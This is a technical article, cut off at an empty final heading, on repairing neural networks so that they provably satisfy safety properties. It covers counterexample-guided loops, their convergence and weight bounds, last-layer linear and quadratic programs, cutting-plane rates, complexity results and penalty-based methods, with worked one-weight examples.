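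1. θ\* satisfies the constraint at every input in S, so a global weight update gives J(θₖ) ≤ J(θ\*).
2. Hence ‖θₖ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖θ\* − θ₀‖ for every k.

All the weights the loop produces lie in a ball around θ₀, and the theorem applies with Θ replaced by that ball. In the earlier one-weight example, θ₀ = 1 and θ\* = 0.2, and every updated weight stays within 0.8 of 1.

The user does not need to know the radius, but any safe network gives an upper limit on it, even if that network performs badly. The user can often build such a network by setting the output layer's weights to zero and its biases to an allowed output. This works for the ACAS Xu property that limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1500, but not for robustness around pictures of different digits, because no single output is correct for all of them.

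The argument also holds for the sum of the absolute changes and for the largest single change. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses linear programming to minimise either measure over the weights of one layer. It provably finds the smallest change that corrects a given list of inputs, which is the kind of global update the proof requires.

If no safe network exists, there is no θ\* and therefore no bound. In that case, either some update has no solution or J(θₖ) grows without limit, by the argument of the classical proof.

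The nearest safe network may perform poorly, as Goldberger and colleagues' experiments showed. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, therefore minimise the training loss plus the largest change to any weight in the repaired layer. Their loss is a sum of squares and so never negative, which means the combined objective is still coercive. In a loop with global updates, the largest weight change could never exceed the objective's value at the best repair.

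### Why the bound fails for a training loss

If J is only the training loss, the inequality J(θₖ) ≤ J(θ\*) still holds, but it no longer bounds the weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 doesn't change the function the network computes, so networks with the same loss can have arbitrarily large weights.

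Such rescaling is fairly harmless because it changes no output. Growing weights are a worse problem when the loss keeps falling as they grow. Classifiers commonly turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function and use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023), in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, point out that with a single training example this loss has no minimum, whatever the architecture. Scaling up the output layer moves the probability closer to 1, but it never gets there.

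The same happens with many examples if the network classifies them all correctly. The repair constraints don't prevent this when the property only compares scores, as robustness does, because multiplying all scores by a positive number doesn't change the sign of v. The weight update then has no solution, and an optimiser returns the weights it had reached when it stopped.

Squared error can also have no optimum when some weights must stay at zero, as in a pruned network. Le and colleagues trained such a network on 100,000 samples to return its 100 inputs in reverse order, a function it can approach only if its weights diverge. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, stopped the divergence but left a higher training loss. Le and colleagues also prove that networks with one hidden layer and a single output always have an optimum for losses such as squared error, whichever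 weights are fixed at zero.

A repair tool can add a similar penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², to any non-negative loss. If C is the value of the combined objective at some known safe network, every update that globally minimizes this objective under the current constraints satisfies ‖θₖ − θ₀‖² ≤ C/λ. A smaller λ changes the original objective less but gives a looser bound.

### Why it fails for local solvers

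If the solver finds only local minima, the weights can grow without bound even with a distance objective, because J(θₖ) may then exceed J(θ\*). This can happen in the network of Boetius and colleagues, again with unbounded inputs, when J is the squared distance from θ₀ = 2.5. Global updates return 2.5, 3.5 and then 1, which is the best repair. At the third update the constraints allow θ ≤ 1 or θ ≥ 4.5, so a local solver that starts from 3.5 may settle at 4.5, then at 5.5, 6.5 and so on. Each of these is a local minimum, and the weights again grow without bound.

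If the inputs are limited to [−10, 10], the local run stops at θ = 13. The resulting network is safe, but it is seven times as far from the original as the best repair is.

### A box on the weights

The most direct remedy limits each weight to an interval around its original value. This makes Θ compact for any J and any solver, but the resulting box may exclude every repair. In the one-weight example, limiting θ to [0.5, 1.5] excludes all the safe weights, and the fourth update has no solution. A repair may still exist outside the box, so the user can enlarge the box and continue. The counterexamples already found can be kept, because the property must hold at those inputs whatever the weights.

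A Lipschitz constant can show that a box is too small to contain a repair. If L is the constant for changes in θ, every network within V(θ₀)/L of the original is unsafe, so a box that lies within this distance contains no repair. In the example the distance is about 0.27, while the nearest repair is 0.8 away. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) uses such a constant for the opposite problem of finding the smallest weight change that breaks a network's robustness.

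Freezing a weight is the same as giving it a box of width zero. Majd and colleagues found that repairing the last layer alone is not always possible. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) describes attempts to repair ten randomly chosen nodes in a network with 64 nodes per hidden layer, and for some choices no solution existed. With a better choice of nodes, the minimized objective was 42.99 after 30 minutes, compared with 40.29 after six hours for the full layer. But to find those nodes, the researchers first had to solve the full problem with an added penalty on weight changes. Wurm includes the set of allowed weights in the definition of the repair problem, along with a limit on how many may change, so a finding that no repair exists always applies to a particular set.

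### Signs of trouble in a log

Boetius and colleagues saw no runaway loops in their experiments. When repairs failed, the cause was a timeout or an update that could not remove the counterexamples. Divergence may be rare in practice, but a tool can check for it with little computation by recording J, the distance from the original weights, the worst violation and the size of the counterexample after each update.

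The clearest warning sign is that the distance keeps growing while the worst violation does not fall. Growth in the distance alone may be harmless rescaling, which one can rule out if the outputs on a fixed set of inputs have changed. In a classifier, the violation can also grow just because the output layer's weights have grown, so it helps to divide the violation by the size of those weights.

When each update finds the global minimum, J cannot decrease from one update to the next or exceed its value at a known safe network. If the logged values violate either condition, the solver has missed the global minimum and the distance bound no longer applies.

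Dividing the violation at each counterexample by the length of the step that removed it gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of v with respect to the weights. On compact sets, this ratio stays bounded for any ReLU network. If it keeps doubling, as it does in the example with inputs (a, b), v is becoming steeper, probably because the weights or the counterexamples are growing without bound. If the weights repeatedly end up on the edge of their box, the box is probably too small.

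## Choosing weights on which the output depends linearly

The convergence theorem requires every weight update to find a global minimum, which no solver can guarantee for a general network. This difficulty disappears if the repair changes only weights on which the output depends linearly, and the simplest choice is the weights of the last layer.

### Repairing only the last layer

The last layer of a network usually has no activation function. Let h(x) be the vector of values, called features, that the final hidden layer produces at input x. The output is then

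y = W h(x) + b.

If a repair freezes all earlier layers, h does not change. For a property that limits a linear combination of the outputs, the violation is

v(θ, x) = c · (W h(x) + b) − d,

where c and d come from the property and θ consists of W and b. The features may depend on x in a very complicated way, but at any one input they are just a list of numbers. Each counterexample therefore adds one linear inequality in the weights, and the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set.

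The weight update is a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints) if J is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, and a quadratic program if J is the squared distance. In both cases, standard solvers find a global minimum or prove that no weights satisfy the constraints.

When a property joins inequalities with "and", each inequality just adds its own linear constraint. Properties that use "or" are harder to handle because the weights that satisfy at least one of the inequalities may not form a convex set.

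The one-weight network is easy to repair this way. With θ frozen at 1, its output on [0, 1] is w − (1 − x) + b, where w is an output weight that starts at 0.5 and b is the output bias, which starts at −0.1. The first search returns x = 1, where the constraint is w + b ≤ 0. The nearest weights that satisfy it are w = 0.3 and b = −0.3. The output becomes x − 1, which is never positive on the region, so the loop stops at the second update. The squared distance from the original weights is 0.08, compared with 0.64 for the best repair of θ.

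### Decoupled networks

In a ReLU network, the weights in earlier layers determine both where each neuron switches on and what it outputs when it is on. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur separate these two roles with what they call a decoupled network, which has two copies of the weights. The activation copy runs as usual and determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output using the activation copy's on/off pattern.

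At first the copies are identical, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes one layer of the value copy. The on/off pattern at each input stays fixed, so the output is exactly linear in that layer's weights. For smooth activation functions, the value copy uses the tangent line at the point the activation copy supplies, so the output is still linear in those weights.

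Their running example is a network with one input and three hidden neurons. It returns −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5, but the specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. A linear program finds the repair with the smallest total change in the weights, which raises one weight by 0.6 and another by about 1.13.

A decoupled network can be discontinuous. In this example, the third neuron switches on at x = 1, and after the repair its value there is no longer zero, so the output jumps by about 1.13. Last-layer repair avoids this problem and needs no second copy, because no activation function follows the changed weights.

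The method can repair a whole region of inputs because a ReLU network divides the region into finitely many polytopes (shapes with flat sides) and is linear on each. Changing the value copy does not move these polytopes. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so a linear property holds on the whole region exactly when it holds at all the corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. A single linear program with a constraint for each key point then finds the smallest repair of the chosen layer, without a loop.

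"Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks" repaired an ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space. The slices produced over 150,000 key points, and the repair took 21 seconds. The property allowed either of two advisories. To keep the problem linear, the repair required whichever of the two the original network preferred at each key point, which may exclude some repairs. The repaired network remained correct on all 5,466 test points that the original handled correctly, and it fixed 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples from outside the ten slices. The other 290 still violated the property, so it did not hold on the full region. The algorithm for finding the polytopes on which the network is linear does not scale beyond two input dimensions for networks of this size.

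### Safe networks outside the restricted set

Freezing most of the weights may rule out every safe network. If two inputs have identical features but need different outputs, no choice of last-layer weights can produce both. On the ACAS Xu slices, only the last layer could be repaired; the linear program had no solution for any other layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier, on 752 images that such classifiers often get wrong. Of the ten layers they tried, seven had a repair, two provably had none, and one run timed out. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the same 752 images lowered it by at least 13.4.

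Decoupling can exclude repairs that changing the same weight in the ordinary network would allow. If we decouple the one-weight network at θ = 1 and let θ′ be the value copy of θ, the output on [0, 1] is x − θ′/2 − 0.1. This output is safe only if θ′ ≥ 1.8, which is outside the allowed range [−1, 1.5]. The ordinary repair θ = 0.2 works because lowering θ moves the peak of the output to the left, which a decoupled repair cannot do.

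*RepTran* (2026) describes three later tools that make different compromises. APRNN also uses linear programming, AutoRIC uses quadratic programming, and PRoViT changes only the final layer so that it can handle larger networks. One variant of PRoViT first fine-tunes that layer for a single pass over the data, then uses a linear program to correct the remaining errors.

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that this combination works poorly on transformers that classify text, because the solver step destroys the generalisation gained by fine-tuning. They also explain that the final layer soon has too few weights to satisfy a growing list of corrections, because it has one row of weights per class and standard language benchmarks have only two to five classes. Their method changes the preceding layer instead. The output is not linear in that layer's weights, so the method approximates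 it linearly, solves a quadratic program, and repeats from the new weights. On two transformers, it corrected every listed input and preserved every prediction it was meant to preserve. Its guarantee depends on checking the actual network at the end, since the approximation may be wrong.

These corrections concern finite lists of inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a last-layer repair that covers whole regions. It computes an interval for each feature and requires the property to hold for every combination of values in those intervals. The product of a weight and a feature is largest and smallest at the ends of the feature's interval, so finitely many linear constraints are enough. Some combinations may not correspond to any input, but the repair must still satisfy the property on them, which can make the change larger than necessary or leave no solution.

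In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair a barrier certificate in stages. A barrier certificate is a function whose sign separates the states a controlled system can reach from the unsafe ones. When a new obstacle appears, they first change only the last layer of the network that represents the certificate, using a linear program with constraints on a finite grid. If the program has no solution, they change the controller and the certificate together, and as a last resort they retrain both near the obstacle. The method succeeded on all their test cases, whereas retraining from scratch failed on most.

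### Kelley's cutting-plane method

When v is linear in the weights, the Blankenship–Falk loop is the cutting-plane method that James Kelley published in 1960 for convex problems with finitely many variables (Oustry and Cerulli, 2025, *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles*).

The worst violation V(θ) is convex because it is the largest of many linear functions of θ, one for each input. Kelley's method handles a convex constraint V(θ) ≤ 0 by replacing V with linear functions that touch its graph from below. At the current weights θₖ, it finds a linear function that equals V there and never exceeds it elsewhere, and requires that function to be at most zero. This constraint, called a cut, excludes θₖ but no safe weights.

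In repair, if the search finds the worst input xₖ at θₖ, then v(θ, xₖ) is linear in θ, equals V at θₖ, and never exceeds V. Adding xₖ to S is therefore the same as adding Kelley's cut.

### A rate of convergence

The classical theorem gives no rate, but Oustry and Cerulli prove one for convex problems. They make these assumptions:

- Θ is non-empty, compact and convex, and v is linear in θ at every input (a constant term is allowed).
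- J is μ-strongly convex for some μ > 0, which means that J(θ) − (μ/2)‖θ‖² is still convex.
- Θ contains a strictly safe network, one whose worst violation is below zero.

Write v(θ, x) = a(x) · θ, where an extra coordinate of θ, fixed at 1, takes care of any constant term. Let θ\* be the best repair and number the updates from zero, so that θ₀ is the solution without constraints. If the loop reaches update k, then

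J(θ\*) − J(θₖ) ≤ 2R²τ² / (μ(1 − δ)²(k + 2)).

Here R is the largest length of the vector a(x) over all inputs. The search may miss up to a fraction δ of the worst violation, and δ is zero when the search is exact.

τ is defined using Lagrange multipliers, which are non-negative numbers assigned to the constraints. At the best repair, finitely many constraints with suitable multipliers balance the pull towards weights with lower J. Let z\* be the sum of these constraints' vectors a(x), each scaled by its multiplier. Then τ is the smallest sum of multipliers that can produce z\*. It is large when slightly tightening all the constraints would greatly increase J at the best repair.

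The proof analyses the same run through the dual problem. For any vector z formed by combining constraints with Lagrange multipliers, let D(z) be the minimum over θ of J(θ) + θ · z. The maximum of D equals the value of J at the best repair. Each weight update maximises D using only the constraints collected so far, and the weights θₖ it returns are the gradient of D at the resulting zₖ. The search then looks for the x with the largest a(x) · θₖ, whose a(x) is the new direction in which D rises fastest.

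The Frank–Wolfe method maximises a smooth concave function in the same way, by repeatedly picking the most promising direction according to a linear approximation. The loop corresponds to the "fully corrective" version, which recomputes the best combination of all the directions collected so far instead of only stepping along the newest one.

Two inequalities then give the rate. Let Δₖ be the cost gap J(θ\*) − J(θₖ), and suppose that the search is exact.

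1. Because D is concave, Δₖ ≤ τV(θₖ), so a large gap implies a large violation.
2. Because J is strongly convex, D is smooth, and the new constraint raises the objective by at least μV(θₖ)²/(2R²).

Each update reduces the gap by at least μΔₖ²/(2R²τ²). This guaranteed reduction shrinks as the gap narrows, so the resulting bound on the gap is proportional to 1/(k + 2). A second theorem bounds safety violations. If the search is exact and k ≥ 2, the smallest worst violation among the first k + 1 weights is at most 27R²τ/(4μ(k + 2)). This limits the number of updates needed to reach a given tolerance.

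Last-layer repair that minimizes the squared distance from the original weights meets these assumptions if a strictly safe last layer exists. The constraints are linear, μ is 2, and a ball around the original weights can serve as Θ. For a property made of several inequalities joined by "and", each pair of an input and an inequality counts as a separate constraint. If the objective is instead the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, the classical theorem still applies, but the rate does not because these objectives are not strongly convex.

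One obstacle to using the bound is that τ depends on the unknown solution, and Oustry and Cerulli leave estimating it efficiently to future work. A known strictly safe network gives a rough upper limit on τ. If v is at most −m at every input for that network and J is never negative, then τ is at most that network's value of J divided by m.

*One-Dimensional Nonnegative Spline Smoothing via Convex Semi-Infinite Programming with a Cutting-Plane Method* (Arai and Kitahara, 2026) applies the result to another model that is linear in its coefficients, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that is fitted to data and must never fall below zero. Arai and Kitahara check the three assumptions and then prove that the squared distance between the computed and optimal coefficients is at most 2/μ times the difference between their objective values, so the coefficients converge too.

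The experiments also show that a conservative condition can worsen the solution. An earlier method guaranteed a non-negative curve by requiring every coefficient to be non-negative, which is sufficient but not necessary. With 101 data points and cubic pieces, its solution had an objective value of 2.42, whereas the cutting-plane loop reached a lower value of 1.72. Interval bounds on features might similarly worsen the solution in last-layer repair, by an amount that will depend on the network.

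### A convex problem on which the loop never stops

Even these assumptions do not guarantee exact termination. Take one weight θ and one input x, both in [0, 2], with

v(θ, x) = 2θx − x² − 2 and J(θ) = (θ − 2)².

This is a last-layer repair with the features 2x and x² + 2, where only the output weight on 2x may change. The constraints are linear in θ, and J is strongly convex. The point θ = 0 is strictly safe because v is then at most −2.

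For a given θ, the worst input is x = θ, so V(θ) = θ² − 2 and the best repair is θ = √2. The loop starts at θ = 2 and finds x = 2, where the constraint 4θ − 6 ≤ 0 lowers θ to 1.5. In general, the constraint at x = θₖ gives

θₖ₊₁ = (θₖ + 2/θₖ)/2.

This is Newton's iteration for √2, which repeatedly follows the tangent of θ² − 2 down to zero. Kelley's cuts are exactly those tangents.

| Update k | θₖ | Worst violation |
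|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.4167 | 0.0069 |
| 3 | 1.414216 | 0.000006 |

The error satisfies θₖ₊₁ − √2 = (θₖ − √2)²/(2θₖ). This is positive whenever θₖ is above √2, so every network in the sequence is unsafe and the loop never stops. Every θₖ is also rational, so it can never equal √2. A constraint at x = √2 would give the best repair immediately, but the search never returns that input.

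In practice this failure hardly matters, because the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each update. The general bound is very loose here. With R² = 52, μ = 2 and τ = √2 − 1, it limits the cost gap at update 3 to about 1.8, while the actual gap is 0.0000025. The second theorem guarantees a violation of at most 0.01 only after more than 7,000 updates, but the loop reaches that level on its third.

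### When the worst input is always a corner

In this example the worst input moves continuously with θ, so the search keeps finding new inputs indefinitely. But in the linear and monotone models of Boetius and colleagues (their Theorems 4.3 and 4.4), some corner of the input box is always a worst input. An n-dimensional box has 2ⁿ corners, so the loop needs at most 2ⁿ + 1 updates.

Theorem 4.3 requires v to be linear in the input, which is different from being linear in the weights. A deep linear network, for example, has several layers but no activation functions. Its output is linear in x, so the loop stops if every update succeeds. But the output multiplies weights from different layers, so the updates are not convex and may be hard to solve. In the √2 example, the updates are easy but the loop never stops.

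Last-layer repair of a ReLU network can have both advantages. Suppose the region is a box and the property is a linear inequality on the outputs, or several joined by "and". Because the earlier layers stay fixed, so do the polytopes on which the network is linear. There are then finitely many key points, and at least one of them is always a worst input. If the search always returns a key point, the argument for corners applies again and the loop terminates exactly. A search that finds a worst input elsewhere can move to a key point by solving a linear program over the polytope containing that input.

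A ReLU version of the √2 example behaves this way. It replaces x² with straight segments that match x² at x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which a few ReLU neurons can compute. The loop again produces θ = 2, 1.5 and 1.4167, after counterexamples at x = 2 and x = 1.5. At the third weight, the worst violation is exactly zero, so the loop stops.

The loop does not need a list of the key points, so it avoids the step that limited Sotoudeh and Thakur to two input dimensions. But it needs an exact search, and the guarantee may be of little practical use because there can be so many polytopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite an estimate that the number of polytopes grows roughly like mⁿ for m neurons and n inputs, which is more than two trillion for an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. The argument fails when all the weights are repaired together, because changing an earlier layer moves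 the polytopes.

When there are few corners, one can impose all the constraints at once instead of adding them in a loop. Boetius and colleagues did this for learned database indexes, which predict where a record is stored. A small neural network chooses one of many linear regression models, and that model predicts the position from a single number. Each property covers an interval and limits the prediction error there to ε, so checking its two endpoints is enough. Minimising the mean squared error under these constraints is a quadratic program.

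They compared this with two counterexample-guided tools, SpecRepair and Ouroboros, on 100 regression models. The success rates include models that already met their specification:

| Method | ε = 100 | ε = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 72% | 97% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |

The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists, so for the 28 of 100 models it failed to repair at the tighter bound, no choice of slope and intercept meets the specification. SpecRepair also failed on 14 models that could be repaired, and Ouroboros on 42.

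## Solving the weight update when the constraints are not convex

When a repair changes only the last layer, every weight update is a linear or quadratic program. Sometimes no choice of last-layer weights makes the network safe, so the repair has to change earlier layers as well. The set S of collected counterexamples is still finite, but each constraint may now be non-convex in the weights. A solver may then return weights that are only locally optimal, or fail to find weights that satisfy the constraints.

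### Why finitely many constraints can already be hard

Take a network with two weights, a and w, that computes w · ReLU(ax), and require its output to be at most 1. At the input x = 1, the weights (a, w) = (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both give exactly 1, but halfway between them, at (2.125, 2.125), the output is about 4.5. So even for this single input, the set of allowed weights is not convex. This happens because w multiplies an activation that depends on a. If a were frozen, the constraint would be linear in w. Repairing L layers jointly can produce products of L weights.

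ReLU can make the constraints non-convex even without such products. In the network with one repairable bias, θ, the constraint at x = 0.5 rules out values of θ between 0.4 and 0.8. A local solver that starts inside this gap moves towards whichever end is downhill, and another constraint may rule that end out.

### The complexity of repair

The complexity class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce efficiently to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A weight update can be written as such a system, with the weights and the neuron values at each collected input as unknowns. So can training, when the task is to decide whether some weights bring the error on a finite data set below a threshold. Wurm cites a proof that training ReLU networks is ∃ℝ-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ, which includes every problem in NP.

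Repair as a whole also has to cover every input in the region. Wurm proves that repair over continuous weights belongs to the class ∃∀ℝ when linear inequalities describe the inputs, the outputs and the allowed weights. Problems in this class amount to deciding whether real numbers exist such that a polynomial condition holds for all values of some other real numbers. If the changed weights must come from a finite grid, repair belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems amount to deciding whether a short candidate exists that passes all of a possibly exponential number of quick tests. Here the candidate is a list of new weight values, and verification consists of the tests.

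These results are upper limits on the difficulty. Wurm conjectures that repair is complete for both classes, which would make it as hard as any problem in them. Repair is at least as hard as verification, because verification is the special case of repair in which no weights can change.

Wurm proves a related theorem about networks without non-linear activations. Such networks are easy to verify when their weights are fixed. If the weights may vary within given intervals, even very narrow ones, deciding whether some weights and some input produce a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete. This question differs from repair, but the result suggests that confining a repair to a small box around the original weights may not make the worst case easy. The proof needs a weight that appears in several places, as in a convolutional layer, and Wurm leaves open the case where no weight is shared.

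### Global solvers for small repairs

If the repair changes one hidden layer and freezes all the later ones, the output at each collected input is piecewise linear in the changed weights. A mixed-integer program can represent this exactly, using one yes/no variable for each pair of a collected input and a ReLU neuron in the changed layer or a later one. Ten counterexamples and 100 such neurons require 1,000 of these variables, and every round of the loop adds another 100. The assistive-robotics repairs described earlier took up to six hours for a single layer of 64 nodes.

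When several layers change, the constraints also contain products of unknown weights. A common approach divides the range of each weight into intervals, bounds the products on every combination of intervals, and discards the combinations that cannot contain a solution. This can still prove that a solution is globally optimal or that none exists, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

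### Penalty training

For larger networks, repair tools usually turn the constraints into penalties and train. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues remove a set of counterexamples as follows:

1. Give every counterexample a penalty weight of 1.
2. Train the network on its usual loss plus a penalty for each counterexample, equal to its violation times its penalty weight. A counterexample that no longer violates the property adds nothing.
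3. Double the penalty weight of every counterexample that is still violated and go back to step 2. Stop when none is left.

The penalty is proportional to the violation rather than to its square, so a finite penalty weight can remove a violation completely. In the one-weight example with S = {1}, any penalty weight of at least 0.36 puts the global minimum exactly at θ = 0.7333, the solution of the constrained problem. A squared penalty would leave a small violation at every finite weight.

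Training may not find that minimum. Suppose it starts at θ = 1.1, to the right of v's peak at θ = 1. On this side, increasing θ reduces the violation, so training moves to 1.25. After one doubling it reaches 1.5, the end of the allowed range, where the violation at x = 1 is still 0.15. Further doubling leaves θ at that limit. Step 3 would therefore repeat forever, although every θ up to 0.7333 satisfies the constraint.

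Some heuristics do not use gradients. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate which neurons contribute most to the faulty behaviour, then adjust them with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples random changes, keeps the best ones, and shifts its sampling towards them. They report accuracy losses typically below 2% when removing backdoors, adversarial weaknesses and unfairness. But they aim to bring a measure such as an attack's success rate below a threshold, so the repaired network may still fail on some of the collected counterexamples. The classical convergence proof requires every update to fix all of them.

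### An algorithm that needs only stationary points

Bigi and Tomassini (2026), in *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization*, require only that each weight update find a stationary point, where the first-order conditions for a minimum hold. Where the function is smooth, this means that the gradient is zero or is balanced by the boundary of the allowed set.

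A function with kinks needs a more general definition of stationarity. Clarke's generalised gradient at a point is the set of limits of the gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. For a function of one variable with slope 3/2 to the left of a point and −1/2 to the right, the generalised gradient at that point is the interval from −1/2 to 3/2. A point inside the allowed set is stationary if its generalised gradient contains zero.

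Let V_S(θ) be the largest violation among the inputs in S. The algorithm starts with a non-empty S, a penalty weight ρ > 0 and a factor σ > 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Find a stationary point θₖ of J(θ) + ρ · max(0, V_S(θ)) within Θ.
2. Search for the worst input at θₖ. If its violation is at most zero, stop.
3. If θₖ violates the property at some input already in S, multiply ρ by σ.
4. Add the worst input to S.

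Their convergence result, Theorem 9, has these assumptions:

- Θ is closed and convex, and X is compact.
- v is continuous in θ and x together. J and v are also Lipschitz in θ near every point, and their generalised gradients vary in a suitably continuous way.
- J is Clarke regular, and so is v as a function of θ for every input x.

A function is *Clarke regular* at a point if its one-sided slope in each direction equals the largest slope in that direction at points arbitrarily close by. Smooth functions and convex functions are regular everywhere. A function is not regular at a kink that points upwards, like the peak of −|θ|. The slope going right from the peak is −1, but the slope going right from points just to the left of it is 1.

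If the algorithm stops, its final weights are safe and stationary for the full repair problem. If it runs forever and ρ stays bounded, every accumulation point of the weights is safe and stationary. If ρ grows without limit, the theorem covers only accumulation points that satisfy a descent condition, which requires that either V is below zero there or some allowed direction reduces V to first order. By Theorem 13, ρ stays bounded if Θ is compact and the descent condition holds throughout Θ. When v is convex in θ, the condition holds if a strictly safe network exists. For a general network, the condition is hard to check in advance.

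Bigi and Tomassini also describe variants that penalise the distance from the previous weights, to stop the solutions from jumping around. In their tests on non-convex problems, the fastest variant took 0.76 and 2.38 seconds on two problems where an earlier penalty method took 26.59 and 33.13, and it reached almost the same objective values. These problems had only two variables, and the tests used a global solver for the non-convex subproblems, so the results give little evidence of how well the variants would repair thousands of weights with a local solver.

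### Why the theorem does not cover the example network

In the one-weight network, the constraint function at the counterexample x = 1 has slope 3/2 to the left of θ = 1 and −1/2 to the right, so it is not Clarke regular there. Its generalised gradient at θ = 1 is the interval [−1/2, 3/2], which contains zero, and J also has slope zero there. The unrepaired weight therefore counts as stationary for every value of ρ, even though it is a local maximum of the penalised objective when ρ > 0. The algorithm may return θ = 1, find x = 1 again, double ρ, and repeat forever.

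The theorem does not apply at θ = 1 anyway, because V also has a peak there and the descent condition fails. A descent solver would leave this point. But the lack of regularity can cause a failure even when every update finds a local minimum.

For θ ≥ 0, the largest violation over S is

V_S(θ) = θ/2 − (distance from θ to the nearest input in S) − 0.1.

Each collected input produces a peak at the weight with the same value, and there is a valley halfway between two neighbouring peaks. Suppose that S starts as {1}, ρ starts at 1 and doubles when necessary, and each update starts from the previous weight and moves in the direction of steepest descent until it reaches a local minimum:

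| Update | ρ | θ | Largest violation on S | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7333 | 0 | 0.2667 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8667 | 0.2 | 0.3333 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2333 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.7667 | 0.25 | 0.2833 |
| Limit | ∞ | 0.7333 | 0.2667 | 0.2667 |

After the first update, the search adds x = 0.7333, which puts a peak at the current weight. The descent is slightly steeper to the right because J decreases towards 1, so the second update ends in the valley at 0.8667. Each later update moves the weight left, but only halfway to 0.7333. The weights therefore converge to 0.7333, which is unsafe. V has slope 1/2 there, so the descent condition holds, and the other assumptions hold throughout this range of weights. Theorem 9 is therefore false without Clarke regularity.

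From the second update on, the weights violate constraints already in S, so this run does not contradict the classical theorem. At the second update, a global solver would have returned θ = 0.5556, which gives a penalised objective of 0.1975 instead of 0.2178. Adding up separate penalties, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues do, would also avoid this problem. Between 0.7333 and 1, the two constraints have slopes of 3/2 and −1/2, so with both penalty weights set to 1, the summed penalty pushes θ to the left.

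The counterexample search tends to produce such kinks, even though a randomly chosen weight almost never lies exactly on one. For fixed weights, a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input. If the worst input is isolated and lies inside the region, v must have a kink there, which means that some neurons are exactly at the point of switching on or off. A small weight change usually switches them, so v often has a kink as a function of the weights at the same place. Properties that use "or" are another source, because the smaller of two functions often has an upward-pointing kink where they are equal.

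A smooth activation such as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, restores regularity. In the example it also removes the trap in the table once the collected inputs are closer together than the width of the rounding, because the valleys between them disappear and the solver can move left. But the smoothed v still has a peak near θ = 1, where its slope is zero, and the penalised objective still has a local minimum at θ = 1.5, the end of the range. The descent condition fails at both points.

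### A gradient method with a convergence rate

Melcher, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, avoid solving a complete weight update in each round. Their method takes one step at a time:

1. From the current estimate of the worst input, compute the gradients of J and v with respect to the weights.
2. Among all directions in which v decreases at a required rate, choose the one closest to the steepest descent of J. A short formula gives the answer.
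3. Take a small step in that direction.
4. Improve the estimate of the worst input with a few steps of gradient ascent.

If v is at most zero at the estimated worst input, or its gradient is zero, the method ignores the constraint and just reduces J.

They prove a rate under three main assumptions. J and v must have Lipschitz gradients that are bounded with respect to the weights. For fixed weights, v must be strongly concave in x, or satisfy a similar condition under which gradient ascent finds a global maximum. Finally, a Łojasiewicz inequality must hold for some exponent q between 0 and 1. It prevents the gradient of the squared violation from vanishing while the violation is still positive. To reach an accuracy of ε, the number of steps grows in proportion to:

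- 1/ε³ for stationarity.
- 1/ε⁶^q, meaning ε to the power −6q, for the worst violation.
- ε to the power −3q/(1 − q) for complementary slackness, the condition that a constraint with slack must not influence the solution.

For q = 1/2, all three step counts are proportional to 1/ε³, so making ε ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many steps. For q = 3/4, the exponent rises to 4.5 for the violation and 9 for slackness.

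Melcher and colleagues warn that the Łojasiewicz assumption may fail for ReLU networks and recommend softplus instead, but smooth networks do not always satisfy it either. The assumption requires the inequality to hold at all weights. Analytic functions are guaranteed to satisfy such an inequality only near each critical point, and only for the difference between the function's value and its value at that point. A close softplus approximation of the example network has a peak where the violation is positive and the gradient is zero, so it breaks the assumption too.

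The requirement of strong concavity in the input is an even greater obstacle for safety repair, since a trained network can have many separate local maxima over its input region. In the experiments, the infinitely many constraints come from different weightings of the training examples, and a quadratic term makes the constraint strongly concave in those weightings. The theorem therefore covers training that is robust to shifts in the data, but not a typical property that must hold for all network inputs.

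Melcher and colleagues tested the classical loop on small tanh networks, using a first-order solver for the updates. The loop failed to reduce the constraint violation on a data set of overlapping digit images and another of heart-disease records, while their own method succeeded on both. The classical theorem assumes that the solver finds a global minimum, so it does not guarantee success here.

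### What a local solution is still worth

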